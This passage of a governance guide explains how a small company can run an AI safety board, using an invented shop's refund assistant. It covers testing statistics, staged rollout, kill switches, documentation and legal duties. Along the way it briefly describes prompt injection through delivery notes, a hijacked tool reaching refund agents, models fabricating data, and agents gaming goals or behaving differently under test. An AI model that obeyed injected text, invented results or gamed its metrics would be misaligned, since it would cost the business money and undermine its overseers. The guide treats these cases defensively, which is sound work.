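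Organisations don't always respect these protections. In the median country, about 14% of respondents to the EDPB's survey reported that their officer received instructions on how to do the job, and in eight countries the figure was above 20%. Only about 23% reported consulting the officer every time a data protection issue arose. The real figures may be worse, because most of the answers came from the organisations themselves. The release lock matters as much as the resolution, because a promise of independence is of limited use to a reviewer who never hears about the feature.

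The booking company handles health data, so it may need a data protection officer anyway. It's safer to have that officer attend safety board meetings and advise without a vote. An officer who votes on how a feature uses patients' data may be helping to make a decision that the officer must review independently.

Makers of medical devices must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that each device is properly checked before release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) lets small firms appoint an outsider to this role, provided the person is "permanently and continuously at their disposal". The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) explains that "small" means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The outsider doesn't have to be on call 24 hours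 a day. According to the UK government, a proposed EU revision would drop the words "permanently and continuously" for smaller firms.

This person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience. The firm may not disadvantage them for doing the job properly, even if they are a contractor. The protection for contractors is the most useful part for a safety board, because a company can get rid of a contractor by not renewing the contract. The booking company should promise its nurse a fixed term and agree to end it early only for a serious reason.

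Stop-work authority, common in industries such as oil and construction, lets any worker who sees a serious danger stop the job, not only reviewers. The workers and their supervisor then deal with the danger, and work resumes when it's safe. This authority comes mostly from company policy, and the legal right in the US is narrower. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help in the usual way.

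Stop-work authority is the best of these models for a live feature. It fits the rule that whoever is on duty may switch the feature off, and the safety board can decide the next day whether to switch it back on. The IRB's rule fits better for a feature that hasn't launched, since nobody is in danger while the company waits.

### Protecting people who object

These powers achieve little if people are afraid to use them. A founder rarely fires an engineer for pausing a launch, and more often leaves them off the next interesting project. WP29 counts delaying a data protection officer's promotion or refusing them a benefit as a penalty if it's a response to their work as officer, and even threatening to do so counts.

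A small company can have a director review any decision to dismiss a safety board member, cut their pay or pass them over for promotion. It should also promise not to blame members personally when a feature they approved in good faith causes harm. Otherwise, each member's safest vote would always be no. WP29 takes the same approach to data protection officers, who aren't personally responsible when their organisation breaks the law.

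In the X-FAB case, the court said that national law must still let an employer remove a data protection officer who lacks the necessary skills, neglects the job or has a conflict of interest. Likewise, a safety board member who never reads the test results shouldn't keep the seat just because the company fears looking vindictive.

Staff who aren't on the safety board need a way to object too. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and tell the directors every quarter about all reports, including those it couldn't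 substantiate. Its employment agreements must not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

A small company can copy most of this at no cost, but anonymity is harder to protect. If only three people at the booking company know how the assistant handles urgent messages, the founder will guess who complained about it. This makes it more important that employees can choose whom to report to. They should be able to go to the outside member or to a director other than the founder, and should have both phone numbers before they have anything to report.

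The law may not help much. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks from AI, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and their company trains very large models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The booking company rents its model, so SB 53 doesn't protect its staff.

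Older laws cover smaller companies. California's general whistleblower law protects employees at companies of any size who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation for reporting breaches in areas such as product safety and data protection, and generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. But these laws mostly concern illegal conduct. In a safety review, an engineer will usually be worried that the assistant is legal but dangerous, and might have no protection for saying so.

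The company can fill this gap by putting the no-retaliation promise in its employment contracts as well as in the directors' resolution. The safety board can't sue the company for ignoring a pause, but an employee with a written promise may be able to sue over losing their job.

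## How does a review run, from first request to release or pause?

This example follows one review from start to finish; the case and all its figures are invented. An online shop with 40 staff sells kitchen equipment. Its customer-service assistant runs on a rented model and handles 20,000 conversations a month. When a customer asks for a refund, the assistant drafts it and a member of staff approves it. The shop now wants the assistant to issue refunds without that approval.

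The feature would act on its own and move money, so it goes to the full safety board. The members are an engineer from the warehouse software team, the head of security, and an outsider who used to investigate card fraud for a bank.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Product manager | The board accepts it or asks for missing facts within 1 working day |
| List of harms, with pass marks | The board and the product manager | 2 working days |
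| Tests | A tester from outside the team | 5 working days |
| Safeguards and second round of tests | The team, then the tester | 5 working days |
| Meeting and decision | The board | Within 2 working days of the last results |
| Staged rollout | Product manager and support staff | At least 3 weeks |
| Monitoring | Support staff | Weekly, with a check by the board after 3 months |

The shop gets a decision within 15 working days. Each board member spends about three hours on the review: half an hour listing harms, an hour and a half reading results and conversations, and an hour in the meeting.

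OpenAI sets similar limits for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed limit. That is understandable for a breach involving several companies, but a small company should set a date for even its hardest reviews, because those are the ones people put off.

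### The request

The product manager writes one page on what the assistant would do, what data and tools it would use, and what would happen if the shop did nothing. The assistant would read the customer's order, apply the refund policy and return up to the full price, which can be $900. Customers now wait two days for a refund because the support staff are busy.

Before any testing starts, the board should ask whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including reducing it. If the shop's warehouse has already scanned a returned item, ordinary software can pay the refund without a model. The product manager takes those refunds out of the request, leaving the cases where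 somebody has to read the customer's explanation, such as a pan that arrived with a broken handle.

The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading might rule out refunds altogether, but a more practical one is that the board should narrow the task until the risk is low. Sending $30 back to the card that paid for the order is a small risk, while sending $900 to any card the customer names is a large one.

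### What could go wrong?

Each board member spends fifteen minutes alone writing down possible harms, and then the board combines the lists. The fraud investigator thinks of people who lie about broken pans. The engineer thinks of the payment system timing out and the assistant paying twice. The head of security worries about messages with hidden instructions to the model.

The agencies' guidance includes a hypothetical scenario close to this one. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, and it adds another company's scheduling tool without checking how much access the tool gets. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent still relies on permission checks made at startup, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop should therefore require its payment system to check permission for every refund.

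An assistant can also cover up a failure even when no one is attacking it. In one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, a model couldn't retrieve the earnings data it needed and made some up. If the payment system is down, the shop's assistant might tell a customer that the money is on its way.

The last harm on the list comes from the shop itself. Agents sometimes reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because its job is to keep a server running. Similarly, if the shop judges its assistant by customer satisfaction, the assistant could get an excellent score by refunding every customer.

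### Set the pass marks first

For each way a harm could happen, OpenAI picks a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and the result it has to reach. The shop does a shorter version and writes down the required results before the tester starts.

Once people have seen the results, they argue about what counts as a failure as well as about the pass mark. Suppose the assistant refunds $8 to a customer who missed the return deadline by a day, as support staff do all the time. The product manager will call it good service, and the fraud investigator will call it a wrong payment. Before the tests, neither knows which answer would help their side, so they can quickly agree that goodwill refunds of up to $10 don't count as failures.

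Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends testing before deployment whether agents carry out tasks accurately and follow policy. The law firm Withers also lists accurate tool use in its summary of IMDA's framework. The tester at the shop therefore checks the payment record as well as the chat, because the agent can send a polite, correct reply and still make a payment for the wrong order. All the tests run on a copy of the payment system that moves no money.

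| Test | Pass mark | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 past conversations, picked at random | No wrong payment | 2 wrong payments | None |
| 50 conversations with the payment system down | No false claim that the shop has paid | 3 false claims | None |
| 60 attempts to cheat the assistant | No attempt gets more than $50 | 9 worked, the largest for $640 | 3 worked, none for more than $50 |
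| 50 valid requests in Portuguese | No customer refused | 4 refused | None |

### How many tests are enough?

The assistant made no wrong payments in the second round of 300 conversations. This limits how often it is likely to make them, but doesn't show that it never does.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that 300 conversations all go well is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a clean run would be quite surprising. It would be even more surprising if the assistant failed more often.

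If n independent tests show no failures, the true failure rate p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to 3/n when p is small.

| Clean trials | The failure rate is below about | Failures this still allows in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
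| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. But a feature that never failed in 300 tests could still make 200 wrong payments a month.

The limit rises with each failure, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. The shop's first round was therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.1%, or around 420 wrong payments a month.

More clean tests lower the worst-case error rate, but they take time. If checking a conversation takes two minutes, 300 take 10 hours and 3,000 take 100. Capping refunds can reduce the shop's possible loss more than extra testing does. With 3,000 clean tests and refunds of up to $900, the worst case is 20 wrong payments a month, or $18,000. With 300 clean tests and a $50 cap, it is 200 wrong payments a month, or $10,000.

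The rule also works only if the team reports every round. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time, and the team runs up to five fresh sets of 300 conversations, stopping at the first set with no failures. The team has a 22% chance of getting such a set without having improved anything. A second round is fair if the team has changed the assistant in between, as it did here, but the board should see the results of both.

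The US standards agency NIST has issued guidance on the statistical validity of AI benchmark tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Official advice on AI agents is less settled. In January 2026, NIST was still asking for public input on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

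### When tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three works only if the test conversations are independent and resemble the ones the assistant will have. Both assumptions fail easily.

If the tester writes 30 messages and turns them into 300 by changing the names and products, the shop has closer to 30 tests than 300, and the limit is nearer 10% than 1%. Running the same message ten times shows whether the model answers it consistently, but not how the model handles a different message.

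A random sample can miss unusual customers. If one conversation in 200 is in Portuguese, there is a 22% chance that 300 random conversations include none, so the shop tests Portuguese separately. Even 50 Portuguese conversations without a failure would show only that the failure rate in Portuguese is below about 6%.

Attackers break the assumption because they don't pick their messages at random. The 300 past conversations date from when a person approved every refund, so people had little reason to trick the assistant. They will try once it can pay refunds itself. Someone who finds a message that works will send it from fifty accounts, and a one-in-a-million failure will then come from the most common message that night.

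The shop shouldn't turn the 60 attempts at cheating into a percentage. OpenAI treats one round of testing a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of it. The shop should treat the attacks its testers find as a lower bound too. If two colleagues found three tricks in an afternoon, strangers with money to gain will find more.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during a test. The shop can reduce this problem by using real past conversations and a realistic copy of the payment system, but it can't be sure of removing it.

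The shop's tester should also include conversations in which a customer argues for forty messages, since the assistant may follow the refund policy at the start but not by the end. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better.

### Choosing the safeguards

After the first round, the team makes five changes:

- The payment system refuses any refund above $50, whatever the assistant asks for, and staff approve the larger ones.
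- The payment system refuses to pay twice for the same item.
- Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
- The assistant can tell a customer that the shop has paid only after the payment system confirms it.
- The assistant can approve a refund but not refuse one. If it thinks the answer is no, a person decides.

The first four put the limit in ordinary software, where a customer's message can't override it. If the team had instead written "never refund more than $50" in the prompt, a clever message might have got around it.

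Under the rule on refusals, the assistant may still misunderstand the Portuguese speakers, but the result is now a delay. The rule also gives the support staff more to read, which the product manager dislikes.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that the approval still works. Withers mentions keeping approval requests easy to understand. At the shop, the approver should see the order, the customer's photo and the relevant line of the refund policy on one screen. Once a week, the head of security slips in two fake requests that staff should reject, and if they approve both, the approval step isn't working as a safeguard.

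### The meeting and the four decisions

Before the meeting, each board member reads the results and twenty conversations, and writes down their views. The tester presents the failures first. The product manager then explains the benefits, the engineer who built the feature answers questions, and both leave.

The safety board can make one of four decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | What it would mean at the shop |
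|---|---|---|
| Release | The feature passes, and the remaining risk is acceptable as it stands | The assistant starts paying refunds for everyone |
| Release with conditions | The remaining risk is acceptable only with certain limits | The assistant starts with a few customers and a daily spending limit |
| More testing | The board doesn't know enough to decide | The tester tries 50 long conversations and reports back in three days |
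| Pause | The board knows of a problem that somebody has to fix | No refunds without staff approval until the assistant resists hidden instructions |

"More testing" and "pause" both keep the feature away from customers, but they require different work. When the board asks for more testing, it has to say what question the tests should answer, how many are needed and by when. Otherwise it is saying no without giving a reason. A pause requires a change to the feature, so running the old tests again won't end it.

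A board can also use conditions to avoid making a decision. "Release, but monitor closely" counts as a condition only if someone is assigned to monitor the feature and knows what to look for.

At the shop's meeting, the fraud investigator points out that the $50 limit applies to each refund, so a criminal with a hundred accounts can collect $5,000. The testers missed this because they used a single account for each attempt. The board already knows what more tests would show, so it decides to release with conditions and adds a daily limit on the total the assistant can pay. With about 3,000 refunds a month averaging $25, a normal day at full scale costs $2,500, and the board sets the limit at twice that, $5,000. Once the assistant reaches the limit, further requests wait for staff.

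The board writes down its decision and reasons by the next working day.

### Releasing in stages

The agencies' guidance recommends deploying agents incrementally, as Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports. Singapore's framework also calls for a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. A staged rollout limits the damage from a mistake and provides real conversations for testing.

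| Stage | Who gets it | Conversations | If there is no wrong payment, the failure rate is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5% of conversations, only from accounts more than a year old | 230 | 1.3% |
| Next two weeks | 25% of conversations, picked at random from all customers | 2,300 | 0.13% |
| After that | Everyone | 20,000 a month | |

The shop can safely start with older accounts because criminals mostly open new ones. For the same reason, it learns little about crime from a first week without problems. The second stage has to include new customers, or the shop will first face serious fraud when it releases the feature to everyone.

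These figures hold only if someone checks for failures. To find wrong payments, support staff need to read just the conversations where the assistant paid, about 345 of the 2,300, which is eleven and a half hours of work. Some mistakes will take longer to show up. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel looks honest until the courier sends proof of delivery, so the shop should recheck the first payments before moving to full release.

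The shop moves to the next stage only when the time is up and the results are good enough. It writes down beforehand what would send it back a stage: two wrong payments in a week, any payment above $50, or a day when the assistant reaches its spending limit.

After full release, support staff check 50 random payments a week. An automatic alarm goes off if the assistant pays more than three times the usual number of refunds in an hour. The alarm is a counter that an engineer can build in a day. OpenAI has a more sophisticated monitor for agents on long tasks, which reviews everything the agent has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user.

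### Running a pause

Suppose instead that the second round of tests goes badly, so the board pauses the feature. The tester hid instructions in the delivery notes of some orders, the assistant obeyed them, and the $50 limit failed because the team had put it in the prompt after all.

One board member phones the product manager and the lead engineer the same day, so they don't first hear of the decision from a group email or the founder. By the next working day, the board sends a written note to the team, the founder, and the support and marketing staff, so that nobody promises customers instant refunds in the meantime.

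The note should make clear what can continue. At the shop, the assistant still drafts refunds for staff to approve, because customers already have that version and the problem doesn't affect it. The engineers can keep building and testing on the copy of the payment system, but they can't connect the assistant to the real one, even for an hour to test the fix.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly limited its pause to its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. Some of it resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes. Safety research moved to the new, more secure systems first. A pause that stops only dangerous work is easier to maintain because fewer people have a reason to want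 it to end.

Exit criteria are the conditions, written when a pause begins, under which it ends. "The assistant must be more secure" is a bad one, because nobody can tell when the team has met it. The shop's note might read:

> The payment system itself must enforce the $50 limit. Someone outside the team will write 200 new delivery notes with hidden instructions, and none may lead to a payment. The head of security will check both by March 20. The board will meet that day, whether or not the work is finished.

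The delivery notes have to be new because the team will have already fixed the assistant to resist the old ones. Even 200 clean results would be weak evidence that the assistant can resist a new kind of attack, so the criteria also include the spending limit.

The board shouldn't add conditions later just because a member thinks of something nice to have. If engineers meet every condition and then get three more, they will stop taking the conditions seriously. But the board has to act on new evidence of danger whenever it appears.

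A pause should come with a date for the next decision, no more than ten working days away, because a pause without one can turn into a cancellation that nobody decided on. If the fix isn't ready by that date, the board takes ten minutes to set a new one, or the product manager drops the feature.

### If the safety board is late

The board will eventually miss its own deadline. For example, one member may be on holiday and another dealing with a server failure, while the shop's team has been ready since Monday.

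If the reviewers miss their deadline, the feature should stay unreleased. Treating silence as approval would be fair to the team and would motivate the reviewers, but reviewers are most likely to be late when the case is difficult or the company is in trouble, and those are bad times to release something unreviewed.

A delay should still have consequences for the board, or it has no reason to hurry. At the shop, deputies replace the missing members on the first working day after the deadline. If the board hasn't decided a day later, the founder and the directors get a message naming the members who haven't voted. The founder can then call the meeting. If the board is late twice in three months, it needs different members or more hours for its current members to do the job.

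### Switching it off at night

Five weeks after the shop released the assistant, the alarm goes off at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The assistant has paid 60 refunds in an hour instead of the usual two. The engineer on call is alone and half asleep.

The engineer doesn't need anyone's permission to act. The shop has written down four steps:

1. Turn off refund payments with the feature flag, and leave the chat running.
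2. Look at the payment record to make sure that money has stopped going out.
3. Phone the next person on the list.
4. Save the logs, and don't change the prompt.

OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but the shop's engineer should switch the feature off first and investigate afterwards, because half an hour of fraud at this rate costs up to $1,500. If the alarm is false, for example because a courier lost a van full of parcels, honest customers wait until morning for their money.

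People may also sleep through an alarm. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's process still depends on people responding to alerts, though the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. The shop's daily limit is already a crude automatic shutdown, since it stops the payments at $5,000 even if nobody wakes up.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. A small company would find it hard to match that speed, but it could easily copy the automatic halt. If the shop's payment software can't read the feature flag, it should treat the flag as off.

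The commentator Goryachev argues that a shutdown plan is a real control only if the company knows who can stop an agent outside business hours and when it last tested the whole process. That is a good standard, and most companies would probably fail it. The shop ran a drill before launch and found that the flag blocked new refunds, but 40 already in the queue still went out. In a second drill, on a Sunday, it found that one of the phone numbers belonged to someone who had left.

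The safety board decides whether to turn the refunds back on. OpenAI's fast track for urgent reports is a precedent for deciding quickly, but the framework sets no deadline in hours. The shop needs one, because an "urgent" request made on a Saturday could otherwise wait until Monday afternoon. Two board members talk by phone before noon. They can keep refunds off, or restore them only for older accounts, with a lower limit, while the team finds out which message worked.

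### When the law requires a shutdown

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act makes stopping a legal duty. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the May 2026 version of Singapore's framework also calls for mechanisms to take malfunctioning agents offline, but only as guidance.

The shop's refund assistant almost certainly isn't one of those, but the tool that ranks job applicants for clinics is. If the booking company sells the tool under its own name, it is normally the provider, even though it rents the model, and the clinic that uses the tool is the deployer.

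Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Under Article 26, the clinic must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create such a danger, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

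For applicant-ranking tools, these duties start in December 2027. They leave a safety board less freedom than it has with refunds. When the law requires an immediate correction, the board can't vote to keep the system running or wait for its next meeting to act. The booking company should also give each clinic its own off switch, because a clinic with a duty to suspend the tool can't wait for a supplier to respond.

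A US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order the shutdown of a model after certain incidents. It was still in committee in September 2026, according to The Next Web. If it passed and the secretary ordered the shop's supplier to shut down its model, the assistant could stop working even though the shop had done nothing wrong, and the support staff would have to handle every refund by hand again.

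## What must be written down, and what does the law require?

When the refund assistant set off its alarm in the night, two board members had to decide by Saturday noon whether to turn the payments back on. Most people remember little besides the result five weeks after a meeting, so the two could decide much faster with a page showing why the board had accepted a $50 cap, what it was still worried about and who had voted against.

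A small company can manage with five documents.

| Document | Length | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | One or two pages | The founder and the directors | Once, with a review every year |
| Intake form | Half a page, or a full page if any answer is yes | Product manager | For every feature |
| Risk and safeguards summary | Two pages | Tester and product manager | For every full review |
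| Decision record | One page | A member of the safety board | For every review |
| Log | One line per event | Whoever took the decision | The same day |

A full review therefore produces four pages. If it produces forty, people will stop reading them.

### The charter

The directors' resolution gives the safety board its power, and the charter holds the working rules. The shop's main clauses could read:

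> 1. **Scope.** The safety board reviews every AI feature with a "yes" or "I don't know" answer on its intake form. A feature counts as released once a real customer uses it, including in a pilot or through a partner.
> 2. **Approval.** No such feature may reach a customer until the board, or the member it assigns, approves it in writing.
> 3. **Pause.** Any member may stop a release for up to two working days. A majority then decides whether to keep the pause. A tie or a missed vote keeps it in place. Every pause has written exit criteria and a date for the next decision, at most ten working days away.
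> 4. **Switching off.** Anyone on duty may switch off a live feature without asking, but only the board may turn it back on.
> 5. **Override.** The chief executive may override a pause only in writing, with reasons, and the override takes effect one working day after every director and board member receives it. If the feature could kill or seriously injure someone, only the directors may override.
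> 6. **Deadlines.** The board decides within 15 working days of a request. If it is late, the feature stays unreleased and deputies step in on the next working day. If there is still no decision a day later, the founder and the directors get a message naming the members who haven't voted.
> 7. **Amendment.** Only the directors may change this charter, after asking the board for a written opinion. A change takes effect ten working days after all staff receive it, and never applies to a feature already under review. The company keeps every earlier version and the reasons for each change.

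The second page can list the members, their deputies and terms, and the rules on conflicts of interest.

The amendment clause is meant for times when the founder has lost an argument. Without it, a founder who wants to release the assistant on Thursday could ask the directors to rewrite the rules on Wednesday. Anthropic has a similar process for its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the directors approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. The ten-day wait will sometimes be frustrating, for instance when a rule clearly makes no sense, but a founder who can't wait can still use the override.

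### The intake form and the risk summary

The intake form starts with the feature's name and owner, the supplier's model and version, and the answers to the eight questions. If every answer is no, the product manager stops there. Otherwise the form continues with what the feature does, who will use it, which data and tools it can reach, what the team plans to add in the next few months, and what happens if the company doesn't build it. It also helps to record whether anyone has already promised the feature to a customer, because the board will want to know where the pressure to build it is coming from.

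The company should also keep the forms for features it rejected or dropped, so that a team proposing the same idea later can start from the old objections. US research ethics boards similarly have to keep a copy of every proposal they review.

The risk and safeguards summary combines two documents that OpenAI keeps separate in its *Preparedness Framework*. The Capabilities Report contains the results of a model's tests and anything that should affect how people interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each, and covers how well those safeguards work, what risk remains and the limits of the evidence. A company that rents its model has much less to report on capabilities, so one document is enough.

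The summary needs one row for each harm, listing how it could happen, the safeguard, the pass mark, the result of every round of tests, and what could still go wrong. It also needs a short paragraph below the rows on what nobody tested. At the shop, that paragraph would have included the fact that every attempt at cheating used a single account, and the fraud investigator might not have had to work that out in the meeting.

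Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover similar topics for all its released models together: the threats it considers, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also include two things that aren't on OpenAI's list for the Safeguards Report. It must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. It must also review its previous report and disclose noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from what it had described. A small company can copy this second requirement by writing one line on what it promised last time and whether it did it.

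GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. This weakness is worse in a company of 40, where the people describing the risks may sit next to the people who built the feature, or may have built it themselves. So the tester should fill in the results, and the product manager shouldn't edit them.

### The decision record

The best model for the decision record comes from medicine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires a research ethics board's minutes to show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also give the reasons for rejecting research or requiring changes, and summarise any disputed issues and how the board resolved them.

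AAHRPP's *Documenting discussions and decisions on research studies and activities*, guidance from a body that accredits research ethics programmes, also calls for recording the names of members who left because of a conflict of interest and when a deputy took someone's place. It requires a summary of disputes that ended with the board accepting the proposal unchanged, which are the easiest to leave out because they have already been settled.

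Draft US guidance on institutional review board (IRB) minutes explicitly doesn't require a verbatim transcript, according to Relias Media's *Draft guidance for IRB meeting minutes calls for documenting a broad array*.

Here is the shop's record for the refund assistant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | The customer-service assistant pays refunds without staff approval |
| Decision | Release with conditions, March 4, 2027 |
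| Present | Warehouse engineer, head of security, outside fraud investigator. No deputies and no conflicts of interest |
| Vote | Two for, one against, no abstentions |
| Evidence | Both rounds of tests. Each member also read 20 conversations |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Customers now wait two days for a refund. After 300 clean tests, up to about 200 wrong payments a month are still possible at full scale. At $50 each, that is $10,000, which the shop can afford |
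| Conditions | The payment system enforces a $50 cap per refund and a $5,000 daily limit, and pays only to the original card. The assistant handles 5% of conversations for a week, then 25% for two weeks |
| Dissent | The fraud investigator voted to pause: "A hundred fake accounts could use up the daily limit before breakfast, and honest customers would get nothing. I want a limit per delivery address first." |
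| Answer to the dissent | A limit per address would also block people in shared houses and offices. New accounts are excluded for the first week. The team will propose a limit that exempts known shared addresses, and the board will vote on it before the 25% stage |
| The approval lapses if | The shop raises either limit, allows refunds to another card, gives the assistant a new tool or starts selling in another country. It also lapses if a new model version fails the saved tests, if support staff miss the weekly payment check twice in a row, or on March 4, 2028 |
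| Next check | June 4, 2027, by the head of security |

The four-line dissent is probably the most useful part. If a hundred fake accounts set off the alarm, the two members on the phone that Saturday will already have an explanation and a partly built fix.

OpenAI has started to ask for something similar before it trains its most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run with reinforcement learning continues. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone else on the team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these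 rules into practice when it published them, and they apply to training, not to releases.

A small board could try the same thing when all three members agree. One of them spends half an hour writing the best case against the release, and the product manager answers it. People asked to object sometimes invent weak objections, but those are quick to answer.

The idea of listing what would end an approval comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the engineer who raises the cap next winter won't have read the decision record, so the shop should also put the warning where that engineer will see it, such as in a comment beside the $50 setting in the payment software: "Changing this ends the safety board's approval."

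Some things change without anyone changing a setting. OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and the expiry date on the shop's record prompts a similar check.

### The log

The log is a spreadsheet of pauses, overrides and incidents, including the small embarrassing ones. The shop's might look like this:

| Date | Event | Who decided | What happened | How it ended |
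|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Switched off | Engineer on call | 60 refunds in an hour, mostly to new accounts | Board restored refunds for older accounts the same day |
| May 18 | Missed deadline | Safety board | Two members were away | Deputies decided on May 20 |
| June 2 | Lock bypassed | Lead engineer | Urgent fix for double payments, with no reviewer available | A reviewer approved the fix on June 3 |

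An override also gets a line, with a link to the founder's written reasons. A serious incident needs a longer record. OpenAI's investigations establish the root cause, scope and impact, and a small company can cover all three in half a page.

Anthropic (2026) has published a list of its lapses, which it compiled in October 2024 after the first year of its scaling policy. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient would have done the same. Outsiders can debate Anthropic's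 reasons only because it wrote the lapse down.

### When the law requires an impact assessment

Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before a feature uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. UK law has the same requirement.

The assessment must describe how and why the organisation will use the data, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address them. The European regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs and advise an assessment if a project shows two of them. The booking assistant shows at least three, because it uses health data, deals with vulnerable people and relies on new technology.

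Whoever decides what the data is for must carry out the assessment. For the booking assistant, that is normally the clinic. The booking company handles the data on the clinic's behalf and helps with the assessment. In practice, the clinic will ask the booking company to draft most of it, since nobody at the clinic knows how the assistant works.

A company that has assessed a feature's risks may still have to stop offering it if the regulator finds the assessment inadequate. Snap assessed the risks of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, before launching it in early 2023. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provisionally found in a preliminary notice that the assessment hadn't adequately addressed the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to suspend My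 AI in the UK until it completed an adequate assessment.

This was, in effect, a threat to pause the feature until Snap met a stated condition. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted it and closed the case without a fine. By then My AI had been available to all UK users for about a year. Snap was still responsible for the assessment even though OpenAI supplied the model, and a general privacy assessment wasn't enough for a chatbot that teenagers confide in.

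A company can avoid writing everything twice by adding two fields to its risk and safeguards summary, one for why the feature needs each kind of data and one for the advice of the data protection officer, if the company has one. It should still check the summary against Article 35, because a summary about wrong refunds can easily leave out privacy.

If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it goes ahead. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases, so a feature that needs this consultation won't fit into a 15-day review.

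### Technical documentation under the AI Act

Most features don't need technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, but high-risk ones will starting in December 2027. The provider must prepare it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the system's purpose and design, its tests and their results, how people oversee it, its risk management, and the changes made over its life.

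Small and medium-sized firms (broadly, fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) may provide this information in a simplified form, and the Act requires the European Commission to produce a template. The 2026 amendment extended the simplified form to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. A company of 12 or even 200 people already qualified, so the change matters to it only because it can keep using the simplified form if it grows somewhat past the original limits.

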